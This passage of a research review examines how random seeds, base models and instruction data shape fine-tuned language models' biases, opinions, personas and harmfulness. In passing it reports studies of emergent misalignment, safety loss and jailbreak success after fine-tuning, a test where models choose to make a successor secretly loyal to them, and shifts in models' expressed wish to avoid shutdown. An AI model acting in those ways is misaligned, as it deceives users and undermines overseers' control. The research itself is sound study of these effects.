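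The researchers also compared the average of their three runs with the original developers' models. Across the 32 biases, the correlation was 0.49 for OLMo and 0.59 for T5. They call these correlations strong and conclude that averaging recovers the original bias pattern. That seems generous, because the averages account for only about 24% and 35% of the variation in the original models' scores (the squares of the correlations).

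Seed noise is only one possible reason for the rest. The original developers trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and T5's original fine-tuning used far more data. Each original model also came from a single run with its own seed. A cleaner test would compare the three new runs with one another, bias by bias, as Huang and Cai did with their item maps for different checkpoints.

### Harmful requests over five seeds

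In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models (Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B) on each of two datasets (Dolly and Alpaca), using five random seeds for each combination. They call both models instruction-tuned, but the names and download links they give belong to the base models. The datasets contain ordinary questions and answers, and the researchers used versions with no questions about safety. They trained each model for five epochs, or passes through the data, and tested it after every epoch on 440 unsafe requests. The harmfulness score is the share of those requests that the model fulfilled.

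In every combination of model and dataset, the model became substantially more harmful than it was before fine-tuning, so this result doesn't depend on the seed. The size of the change is less certain. In the most extreme case, Llama trained on Dolly for four epochs, scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. A smaller effect could have gone unnoticed with a single run. The Llama models were more harmful on average at a higher temperature, which makes word choice more random, but the ranges at the two temperatures overlapped so much that one unlucky seed could have led to the opposite conclusion.

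The extreme case gives a rough estimate of the noise in comparisons of siblings. The range of five draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.33 standard deviations, so

$$\sigma \approx \frac{0.09}{2.33} \approx 0.04$$

The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of $0.04\sqrt{2}$, about 0.057. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the difference has to be at least 1.96 times that, or about 0.11. If one sibling fulfilled 70% of unsafe requests and another 78%, retraining both with new seeds could easily reverse their order.

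The standard deviation of 0.04 includes sampling noise, because these models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7. With one answer to each of 440 requests and an average score near 0.78, sampling can contribute a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{0.78 \times 0.22/440}$, about 0.02. Variances add, so the seed would still contribute at least $\sqrt{0.04^2 - 0.02^2}$, or about 0.035.

A bigger problem is that Fraser and colleagues singled out this case as the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and number of epochs, so 0.04 is probably too high for a typical fine-tune. The estimate also covers only small models on one test.

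### How many runs a comparison needs

If researchers train $n$ models with each recipe and the seed spread is the same for both, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$SE = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.04 and five runs of each recipe, this is about 0.025, so an observed difference of 0.05 would just stand out. Planning an experiment requires a somewhat larger margin. If the true difference were exactly 0.05, the observed one would fall short about half the time. To have a 90% chance of detecting a true difference $\Delta$, researchers need

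$$n \ge 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

| True difference | Runs per recipe if σ = 0.02 | Runs per recipe if σ = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 14 |
| 0.03 | 10 | 38 |

These numbers apply only if $\sigma$ is already known. A single run of each recipe gives no information about $\sigma$, even when one run of each would be enough to detect the difference.

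Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, used this formula after repeat runs invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. They were fine-tuning models to reason in Greek and had spent weeks comparing datasets by accuracy on a Greek reasoning test. When they retrained one configuration of a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model with three seeds, the scores were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The spread from training was about twice the 3.4-point sampling error they had expected from a test of that size. Confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would have taken about 11 runs per recipe, and confirming an effect of 3.2 points would have taken about 40.

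They measured task accuracy, so the 7.7-point range may not apply to character. Some habits in the same three runs were much steadier:

| Seed | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning in Greek (share) | Length of reasoning (words) | Requested answer line missing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 1.00 | 132 | 10 |
| 43 | 68.7 | 1.00 | 148 | 41 |
| 44 | 76.4 | 1.00 | 152 | 3 |

All three models reasoned in Greek, though the share of Greek reasoning was already at its maximum and had little room to vary. The length of the reasoning varied moderately. The models differed widely in how well they followed instructions, with one leaving out the requested answer line 41% of the time and another only 3%. So some parts of a model's manner can be stable across seeds while others are not, and researchers have to check each one.

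The table also shows that three runs give only a rough estimate of $\sigma$. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate it at 4.4 points, but the 95% interval is 2.3 to 27.7. Two of their runs have similar results, and the third is far lower. If training occasionally goes wrong in this way, the results don't follow a normal distribution, and formulas that assume they do can be misleading.

Researchers also can't safely borrow $\sigma$ from another recipe. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard deviation of accuracy on trivia questions was 0.001 over three runs of ordinary SFT and 0.016 over four runs of a two-part method. The seed's effect can also depend on the base model. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) fine-tuned seven small models, all pretrained on invented data about cities, with 14 seeds each.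 The seed made little difference to models that learned the new task clearly well or clearly badly, but a large difference to those near the boundary between the two.

When a recipe has several stages, repeating only the last one doesn't measure the spread of the full process. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, which also repeats a final RL stage from one shared checkpoint, notes this limitation. Repeating only Tülu 3's RL stage would likewise leave out any variation from SFT and DPO, the stages that most changed where the model yields.

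Even when nobody has repeated the training, dividing the gap between two single runs by $1.96\sqrt{2}$, or 2.77, gives the standard deviation across seeds that would be needed to explain it. Under jailbreaks, V3 gave unsafe answers to 36.4% of questions and R1 to 85.9%. Seeds could plausibly explain this gap only if their standard deviation were about 18 points, more than four times the estimate from the extreme case of Fraser and colleagues. By contrast, Olmo 3's Instruct and Think had deference scores of 0.37 and 0.41 on the moral accounts, a gap that a standard deviation of only 0.014 could explain.

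### Persona training and sycophancy

Researchers who train models to have a particular character seldom report how much that character varies between seeds. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained assistants from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families to have 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving and sycophantic. To measure the result, they told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it in its answer without naming it. A judge model then guessed the choice from the answer. They used the guesses from 25,000 such answers to rank about 150 traits for each model.

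The three assistants' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 with each other before the training and 0.87 afterwards. Because these models have different bases, the remaining disagreement includes the effect of the base as well as seed noise and measurement error. Seed noise therefore can't have been very large for the ranking as a whole, although a single trait could still move a good deal. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) relies on a similar argument. It reports on 30 variants trained from five base models with one seed, and offers the consistency across the bases as partial evidence that the effects are robust.

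Full repeats exist for a related task, training models to imitate individual people. *StudentSim* (2026) repeated the whole process three times. One of its two scores for imitating chess players averaged 0.5150, with a standard deviation of 0.0009 between runs. That spread is very small, but the score is an average over 30 players, so it could hide a new seed making the imitation better for some players and worse for others.

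A search found no study that repeated the same fine-tuning with several seeds and reported how much sycophancy changed. Differences of a few points in sycophancy between models built on the same base are therefore hard to interpret.

### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misbehave much more widely, which is called emergent misalignment. In the original case, GPT-4o learned to write insecure code and then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Because the training is short, emergent misalignment seems like a good case for measuring how much results vary between random seeds.

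Even so, the largest comparison used one seed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each, for 104 runs, and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour. Their main score is 0 if fine-tuning changed nothing and 1 if the model became as bad as the test allows. They say their error margins don't include variation between seeds, and that repeating all the runs would have needed far more computing.

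Their margins account for the choice of questions but not for seed noise, which could affect the ranking. Qwen3-8B scored 0.236 and Gemma-3-12B scored 0.220, and these margins don't overlap. Each score is an average over 13 fine-tunes, which reduces seed noise. If a single fine-tune had a standard deviation of 0.04 (a figure borrowed from the harmfulness example), the average would have one of $0.04/\sqrt{13}$, or 0.011, and the difference between two models would have one of about 0.016. That is as large as the gap between Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, so their order could be due to chance. Ministral-3-14B, at 0.565, would still be well ahead of Llama-3.3-70B, at 0.306. For sycophancy alone, the average change ranged from 0.000 in Qwen3.8-27B to 0.438 in the Ministral model, which is also too wide a range for seed noise of this size to explain.

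The choice of questions also had a large effect. Most studies of emergent misalignment use a short list of open questions, often only eight. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tunes with identical scores on those eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of eight kinds of misbehaviour, most often deception. Training with more seeds would not reveal such differences if the questions don't cover the behaviour that changed.

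Smaller studies have the same problem. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for bad financial advice and 27.3% for bad sports advice. With 1,344 answers per model, sampling noise is unlikely to explain why the financial model is 7 or 8 points worse. But a seed spread of 4 points would be enough to explain it, so the rates don't establish that financial advice is the most harmful of the three.

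Some researchers do repeat their training. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) generally uses three seeds and reports the mean, which is more reliable than a single run but doesn't show how much the runs differed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes five repeats of a fine-tuning method that changes a model's beliefs through synthetic documents. The results were close together even though each model was scored on only about 200 to 245 answers. Each repeat used a different sample of documents, so the differences between them combine data, seed and sampling effects. The repeats also cover only one setting of an earlier version of the method.

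### Why the spread is rarely known for large models

Cost is the most obvious reason not to repeat a run. DeepSeek's one full-scale run of R1-Zero cost an estimated $202,000, so five would have cost about a million dollars. The cost of even cheap runs adds up. When Fraser and colleagues extended their study to GPT-4o mini, OpenAI charged $37.95 for each run on Dolly and $17.42 for each run on Alpaca, and they repeated only the Alpaca training.

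Developers also have little commercial reason to train the same model twice, when they could use the computing to try a different setting that might work better. Even if they did repeat a run, comparing it with the released model could mislead, because developers release their best candidate. If the Allen Institute repeated the winning Olmo 3 run with a new seed, the new model would probably score somewhat lower on the tests the institute had used to choose the winner.

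Outside researchers usually can't repeat the fine-tuning. Meta and DeepSeek have published weights but not their full post-training data, and companies such as OpenAI don't release the weights of their main models either. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 are exceptions because their data and code are public.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used Tülu 3's public recipe to post-train small base models with at least two seeds each. They found that copies from the same base refused nearly the same requests. This makes it more plausible that a second Olmo 3 Instruct would yield on much the same questions as the first, but someone would have to train one and compare the two models' item maps to find out.

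## Swapping instruction data between base models

When two assistants differ in both their base model and their fine-tuning data, comparing them can't show whether the base or the data produced a habit. Itzhak and colleagues separated the two effects with a method they call cross-tuning. They took two base models whose developers had fine-tuned them on different instruction datasets, and trained each base on both datasets.

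### Two bases and two datasets

The base models were OLMo-7B from the Allen Institute and T5-11B from Google. OLMo's developers had fine-tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants. T5's developers had used Flan, which turns more than 1,000 language tasks into single instructions with answers. Fine-tuning each base on each dataset with three random seeds produced 12 models.

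The researchers chose OLMo and T5 because the developers' own fine-tuned versions had opposite biases. One test measures belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of by its logic. On logically valid arguments, the score fell from 0.04 to −0.32 when the Allen Institute fine-tuned OLMo, and rose from −0.03 to 0.50 when Google fine-tuned T5. Swapping the datasets should swap the signs if the instruction data caused this difference, but the signs should stay the same if the base models caused it.

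On one of the 32 biases that Itzhak and colleagues measured, all six OLMo models had negative scores and all six T5 models had positive ones, whichever instruction dataset they were trained on. But the researchers chose these two base models partly because they differed on this bias.

### From answers to a bias vector

Thirty of the 32 biases come from a benchmark about decisions at work. In the anchoring test described earlier, if $a_1$ is the share of resources the model allocates after the plain question and $a_2$ the share after the anchor, the score in its simplified form is

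$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

The factor $k$ is 1 or −1, chosen so that a positive score means the model's answer shifted in the direction people's answers usually do. For anchoring, $k$ is −1. A model that answers 50% to the plain question and 70% after the anchor scores 20/70, or 0.29. A model that answers 50% both times scores 0, but so does one that ignores the question and always picks the same option, so a score of 0 doesn't prove good reasoning.

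Each of the 30 biases has 1,000 test cases, five for each of 200 scenarios, such as a quality manager at a semiconductor company allocating test equipment. Tests for the other two biases compare how often the model picks a particular option with and without the element that should trigger the bias.

Itzhak and colleagues call the list of a model's 32 scores its bias vector. The straight-line distance between two models' vectors measures how much their biases differ. The researchers also made a longer list of 6,000 scores for each model, with 200 scores for each of 30 biases, one per scenario.

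### Grouping the models

If the base determines a model's biases, models with the same base should be close together. Itzhak and colleagues tested this by sorting the models into two groups, first by base and then by instruction data, and checking which sorting gave tighter groups. Their main measure was the silhouette score. For one model, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its own group and $b$ its average distance to those in the other group. Its silhouette is

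$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

and the score of a grouping is the average over all the models. It is near 1 if the groups are tight and far apart, near 0 if a model is no closer to its own group than to the other, and negative if the models are in the wrong groups.

| Grouping | Silhouette, 32 bias scores | Silhouette, 6,000 scenario scores |
|---|---|---|
| By base | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
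| By an algorithm without labels | 0.104 | 0.052 |
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 |

K-means, the algorithm in the third row, divides the models into the two most compact groups it can find, without using any information about their training. On the scenario scores, this grouping matched the models' bases with only two exceptions.

To test for significance, the researchers shuffled the group labels 100 times and checked whether the real labels scored higher than at least 95% of the shuffles. Grouping by base model passed on both the 32 bias scores and the scenario scores. Grouping by instruction data passed only on the scenario scores, where its silhouette was about half that of grouping by base model. The instruction data therefore had a detectable effect too, though the paper's summary emphasises the base model.

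### How strong the base effect is

Even 0.104 is a low silhouette score. Models with different bases were 1.33 apart on average, and models with the same base were 1.18 apart, so changing the base added about 12% to the distance. Changing the instruction data added about 4%. Someone who knew only a model's biases could often guess its base, but the groups overlap a great deal.

Much of that overlap comes from the seed, since even two runs with the same base and data were typically about 1.1 apart. Itzhak and colleagues published every run's scores, so we can estimate the base effect, recipe effect, interaction and noise using the formula near the beginning. Across the 32 biases, roughly 12% of the variation between single runs is associated with the base, 6% with the instruction data and 4% with particular pairings of the two. The rest, nearly 80%, is variation between runs that differ only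 in their seed. These shares are rough because there were so few runs, but they suggest that the base mattered about twice as much as the data and that neither predicts a single model's biases well, which is a more modest conclusion than the paper's.

The averages also hide large differences among the biases. The table shows mean scores over three seeds for four of them, chosen here because they behave so differently.

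| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Loss aversion | 0.19 | −0.09 | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| Information bias | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.04 | 0.45 |

The framing effect, choosing differently when the same facts are worded differently, varied with the base model. Every OLMo model scored higher on it than every T5 model. Loss aversion, weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, varied with the instruction data. It was positive in all six models trained on Tulu-2 and at or below 0.01 in all six trained on Flan. Information bias, gathering information that can't affect the decision, was high on average only for T5 trained on Flan, so it seems to depend on the combination of base and data. With 32 biases to choose from, some patterns this clear could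 arise by chance. Still, "biases come from pretraining" seems too broad a description of this table.

### What it means for a bias to come from pretraining

Before fine-tuning, neither base model showed much belief bias or much of the certainty effect, a preference for sure outcomes over more valuable uncertain ones. Itzhak and colleagues therefore propose that pretraining leaves a "latent bias", which instruction tuning of almost any kind then brings out. They assume this latent bias in their causal model and didn't look for it inside the networks.

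In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) studied models that abandon a correct answer because the prompt hints at a wrong one. In most of the models, four kinds of hint worked largely through the same few attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. These heads already carried the hints' influence in the pretrained models. Fine-tuning a base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples, none containing a hint, was enough to activate the heads in chat format, which is close to what a latent bias would look like.

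*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) attributes a larger role to post-training. Four of its five base models gave in to such hints only 0.2% to 4% as often as the assistants made from them. The bases had some internal signal for giving in, but post-training made it three to five times stronger and changed its direction. Gupta and colleagues, by contrast, found that most bases follow hints in plain text, so the choice of test probably explains part of the disagreement. If a tendency is almost invisible in the base and strong in every assistant trained from it, whether it "comes from" pretraining depends partly on how the phrase is defined. The cross-tuning result addresses only the narrower question of how much two assistants' biases differ when their bases or their data differ.

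### Architecture, LoRA and missing stages

OLMo and T5 differ in more than their pretraining text. OLMo uses a single decoder to process the prompt and generate the answer, like most current language models. T5 processes the prompt with an encoder and generates the answer with a separate decoder. T5 is also larger. Any of these differences could produce distinct biases, and grouping models by base doesn't separate their effects.

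The use of LoRA is a second problem, because it may leave more of the base intact than full fine-tuning does. Itzhak and colleagues checked that their models achieved at least 85% of the original fine-tunes' improvement on the MMLU knowledge test, but the biases were reproduced less fully. Google's Flan-T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, 0.90 for favouring its own group and 0.86 for preferring the status quo. The LoRA versions of T5 trained on Flan averaged 0.10, 0.19 and 0.19. They were also trained on only a small sample of Flan, so LoRA may not be the main cause. Whatever the cause, the instruction tuning tested in the experiment was weak, at least for T5.

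To check their result on fully fine-tuned models, the researchers tested six that other groups had published. Three are built on Meta's Llama 2 7B and three on Mistral 7B, and each was trained on either Tulu-2 or ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. On the scenario scores, the silhouette was 0.096 when the models were grouped by base and 0.014 when grouped by data, compared with −0.001 for random groups.

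This answers the LoRA objection fairly well, since the developers of these models trained all the weights. It also answers most of the objection about architecture, because Llama 2 and Mistral are decoders of the same size and similar design. But neither score is marked as significant, and with six models neither could be. Six models can be divided into two groups of three in only ten ways, so even the best grouping would match one random shuffle in ten, and significance requires fewer than one in twenty.

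Grouping the six models by base also groups them by who trained them. All three Mistral models came from one source, called DICE in the paper, while the Llama models came from the Allen Institute and the Vicuna project. Some of the similarity among the Mistral models could therefore come from DICE's training settings. Two of the Mistral models are also versions of the same Tulu-2 fine-tune, which would make the group look more alike.

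*Alignment Pretraining* offers a cleaner test of whether pretraining text matters, because its base models have identical architectures. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave each base the same SFT on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. They tested each model on scenarios where it had to choose between an acceptable action and a harmful one, such as making its successor secretly loyal to it. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model pretrained without the added documents chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model pretrained with them.

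So a difference in pretraining text can survive SFT and preference training, in models that differ in little else. However, the added documents directly targeted the test, with about 2,800 for each question, and ordinary bases don't differ in such a targeted way. The pattern also didn't hold for another base, which had seen extra documents about badly behaved AI. It chose the harmful action more often than the ordinary base before post-training, 51% against 45%, but less often afterward. Each base was pretrained only once.

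Neither the main experiment nor the replication tests how preference training or RL would affect cognitive biases. DPO considerably changed where Olmo 3's Instruct model yields under pressure, so leaving out preference training could make the base model seem more important than it is in a finished assistant.

### Stances after the same fine-tuning

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) also trained several base models on different instruction datasets, but they trained all the weights and measured opinions. They used Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion. They trained each model separately on WildChat, which consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, and on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions. They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?",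 and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral.

Here the instruction data had a large effect. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training on Alpaca raised it by 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes resemble the datasets. Among the examples that touched on the test topics, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. The other base models showed the same general pattern.

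Bhatia and colleagues also tested preference training, which the cross-tuning experiment left out. With two widely used preference datasets, three different algorithms barely changed the stances that SFT had set, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers in those datasets seldom express different values. The researchers then wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When the supportive answer was the preferred one, DPO raised the small Llama model's support on immigration by 0.53, while PPO left it unchanged. Adding DPO to a cross-tuning experiment could therefore shift the models' stances or leave them largely as SFT set them, depending on how the answers in each preference pair differ.

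This result is compatible with the one on cognitive biases. Bhatia and colleagues didn't calculate how much of the variation is associated with the base model, and WildChat supplied over five times as many examples as Alpaca, so the amount of training differed as well as its content. Still, their result suggests that opinions depend more on instruction data than cognitive biases do. In the three-base experiment of Liu and colleagues, the recipe also affected opinions more than the base did. A plausible reason is that instruction data often includes opinions on immigration but almost never includes examples of the framing effect.

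### One persona, several starting models

Persona training can be used to test the same question with a much more forceful recipe, designed to produce a particular character. Maiya and colleagues applied theirs to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. All three had already been post-trained as assistants, so any difference that remained after persona training could come from pretraining or from the companies' own post-training.

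The recipe begins with a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". GLM 4.5 Air, a larger model, answers a set of prompts in the character it describes, and the assistant being trained answers the same prompts as it normally would. The assistant is then trained with DPO to prefer GLM's answers to its own. Finally, it writes 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and is trained on these texts with SFT.

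Before training, the three assistants had different manners. Qwen tended to choose traits such as "methodical" and "formal", Llama was more colloquial, and Gemma was excitable and even anxious. Training them on the "loving" persona, a gentle assistant that offers hope and support, raised the correlation between their trait rankings from 0.44 to 0.87. For that persona, at least, the same training produced largely the same character in all three.

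Some of the agreement may come from GLM, which wrote the model answers for all three assistants and also judged which traits they showed. Training also strengthened the assistants' preferences among traits. Stronger preferences give more repeatable rankings, so the correlation would probably have risen somewhat even if the characters had not become more alike.

The persona was less firm in Qwen than in Llama or Gemma. Maiya and colleagues began a conversation with an answer in the original assistant's voice, had the trained model continue it, and checked whether a classifier could still recognise the persona. The classifier's score (maximum 1) was 0.95 for Llama and Gemma but 0.86 for Qwen. Qwen had also scored lowest after the DPO stage alone, at 0.66.

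Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) made a second Qwen–Gemma comparison in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*. They trained a cautious attitude to money and other resources into two Qwen and two Gemma models with 9 to 31 billion parameters. They call the original versions base models, but all four could already follow a character description in a system prompt, so these models also seem to be finished assistants.

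The constitutions describe an exact degree of caution. The value of $x$ dollars to the model should be

$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

A coin flip between $100 and nothing has an average value of $-(0.5\,e^{-1} + 0.5)$, or −0.684, the same as a guaranteed $38. The model should therefore prefer a guaranteed $40 to the coin flip, and the coin flip to a guaranteed $30. The researchers wrote 12 versions of the constitution and trained each into all four models. Each model's teacher was a copy of the same model with the constitution in its prompt, so each model learned its own interpretation of the character, unlike Maiya and colleagues' assistants.

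With the constitution in the prompt, all four models behaved about equally cautiously. After training, without that prompt, the two Gemma models nearly matched their teachers on the main test, while the two Qwen models fell well short. Gemma changed little over the first few million tokens and then improved steeply, whereas Qwen improved early and levelled off. Both sizes within each family behaved alike, so the difference probably comes from something the family shares, which could be pretraining data, architecture or the post-training done by Google and Alibaba.

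The gap between the families depends on the test, though. Dhoot and colleagues also changed the format, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely" or having the model act through a software tool. On these versions, the best Qwen students chose the right option 90% and 95% of the time on average, better than their prompted teachers. One Gemma model that had seemed to succeed on the main test was too cautious in every case testing whether it would still accept a favourable gamble.

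All four models came to prefer immediate rewards more strongly, a side effect the constitutions had not asked for. Their expressed wish to avoid being shut down or replaced also changed, but it rose in some models and fell in others.

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found more regularity in how a persona spreads. It fine-tuned five assistants from different families to show an unsafe persona on one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the persona appeared on that subject and on others, such as cooking. The two rates often had a consistent relationship. Training only the earlier layers made the persona spread more than training only the later ones, and for several pairs of subjects this effect followed a similar curve in all five models. One of the five, a Falcon model, uses the Mamba architecture, which is quite unlike that of the other four.

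## Training three base models on the same mixtures of opinion

Liu and colleagues varied the balance of opinion in training data to see how closely a model follows it. They trained Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B on survey answers, with one group's view making up from 0% to 100% of the examples, and used five sequences of training methods. Swapping WildChat and Alpaca can't isolate the effect of this balance, because the two datasets differ in subject, length and source as well as in the opinions they contain.

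### The survey answers and the training sequences

The questions come from OpinionQA, a collection of Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The researchers compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people with at most a high school diploma, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. They kept only questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion. They trained the models on half of these questions, using 25 reworded versions of each, and held out the other half.

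Every sequence began with SFT, which also taught the models to answer with an option number. One sequence stopped there, and the others continued with DPO, GRPO (the algorithm behind R1-Zero), or both in either order. The last stage used the uneven mixture, and any earlier stage used a balanced one. The mixture determined which group's answer the model imitated in SFT, which answer counted as preferred in DPO, and how often each group's answer earned the reward in GRPO.

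### Agreement and amplification

If a model gives the first group's most common answer to $n_1$ questions and the second group's to $n_2$, its agreement with the first group is

$$\text{Agr} = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

Amplification measures how far agreement goes beyond the first group's share of the training data, $p$, in the direction of the majority:

$$\text{Amp} = \begin{cases} \text{Agr} - p & \text{if } p > 0.5 \\ p - \text{Agr} & \text{if } p < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

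Suppose 60% of the training answers are Democratic. On 100 questions, the trained model gives the Democrats' answer 72 times, the Republicans' 24 times and some other answer 4 times. Its agreement is 72/96, or 75%, so its amplification is 15 points.

Liu and colleagues averaged this score over the eight uneven mixtures between 10% and 90%. A model that always gave the majority opinion in its data would average 25, one that matched every mixture would average 0, and one that stayed balanced regardless of the data would average −25. The table shows the results on covered questions, averaged over party, education and religion.

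| Training sequence | Llama 3.1 | Qwen3 | OLMo-2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14.3 | 15.9 | 16.0 | 15.4 |
| SFT, DPO | 17.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| SFT, GRPO | 11.7 | 2.1 | 12.8 | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | 3.5 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | 17.2 | 8.7 | 12.8 | 12.9 |
| Average | 12.9 | 9.5 | 12.4 | 11.6 |

Averaged over the three attributes, every training sequence amplified the majority view in every base. Among the 45 combinations of sequence, base and attribute, the only negative score was −5.7, for Qwen3 trained on education with SFT, GRPO and then DPO. The training sequence accounts for about three quarters of the variation among the 15 averages, and the base accounts for less than a tenth. The rest comes from particular pairings of sequence and base, or from chance. For example, GRPO after SFT amplified the majority view much less in Qwen3 than in OLMo-2 for all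 three attributes.

The researchers also repeated the party experiment with three random seeds. The standard deviation in agreement between runs was typically 1 to 8 points, depending on the base and sequence. Each score in the table averages 24 final-stage runs, so seed noise is unlikely to explain the gap between 4.4 and 16.5.

The choice of base had little effect partly because of the study's design. In four of the five sequences, balanced training had brought the models close to 50% agreement before the uneven data arrived, so any leanings from pretraining were mostly gone. Nobody knows what those leanings were, because the untrained bases picked the first option on at least 94.9% of questions. The fifth sequence, SFT alone, applied the uneven data directly to the bases, and they still ended up within 2 points of one another. When the researchers started from finished assistants instead,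 the models again ended up almost the same after SFT but differed more after DPO and GRPO.

The training also directly targeted the trait that the test measured, whereas ordinary post-training data contains few answers to survey questions, mixed in with other material. SFT still amplified the majority view when the researchers added five times as many general-knowledge questions, so dilution alone doesn't seem to prevent this. But the experiment mainly shows how far a training recipe can move the opinions it targets. It is a poor guide to habits that instruction data rarely covers, such as the cognitive biases that followed the base model more closely in the cross-tuning experiment.

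### Opinions or option numbers

On questions outside the training data, agreement also shifted with the mixture, mostly between 30% and 70%, and then levelled off. The shift was smaller than the change in the mixture, and 43 of the 45 amplification scores were negative. It was weakest for education, where the scores averaged −15, compared with −3 for party and −5 for religion. This may be because the answers that divide graduates from non-graduates have less in common across questions than those that divide the parties, which leaves less of a general outlook to learn.

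A further test raises doubts about whether the models learned opinions. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the mixture mostly reversed too, so a model trained on more Democratic answers would tend to give more Republican ones. The training examples kept the options in their original order, so a model could do well in training by learning that the answer to a question is "2" without learning what option 2 means.

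A general habit of choosing higher-numbered options could even explain part of the shift on new questions. Evangelicals' most common answer had the higher option number on 67% of the covered religion questions, so the habit would look like evangelical opinion on any new questions where that pattern holds.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) guarded against this problem by scoring every question with the options in both orders. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model on examples that all favoured one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism. Each training question described an everyday decision with two possible actions. With SFT, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including ones about work and family, topics absent from the training questions. They also increasingly took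 that side when answering in their own words, according to an AI judge. So multiple-choice training can teach a model more than which option number to pick, at least when every example favours the same side.

The group labels in the opinion experiment also need care, because the two groups' full distributions of answers are similar on many of the questions. If 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans say yes to a yes-or-no question, the method counts "yes" as the Democratic opinion and "no" as the Republican one.

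### Why the methods give different results

Some of the amplification comes from recording only a model's most likely answer. A model that learned a 60:40 mixture perfectly would give the Democratic answer a probability of 60% on every question, so its recorded answer would be Democratic every time. SFT pushes a model towards matching the proportions in its training data in this way. On a confidence scale from 0 (all options equally likely) to 1 (certain), models trained with SFT alone on balanced data scored below 0.25.

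Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities and still found amplification, but less of it, with the largest drop after SFT. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because the check measures whether a model's probabilities are closer to one group's answers or the other's. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans say yes, a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% is above the Democrats' 55% and gets an agreement score of 100%, even though it reproduces a 60:40 mixture exactly. Comparing the model's probabilities directly with the training mixture would avoid this.

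DPO does sharpen a majority. Its objective implies that, if training ran to its optimum, the log-odds between the two groups' answers would become

$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

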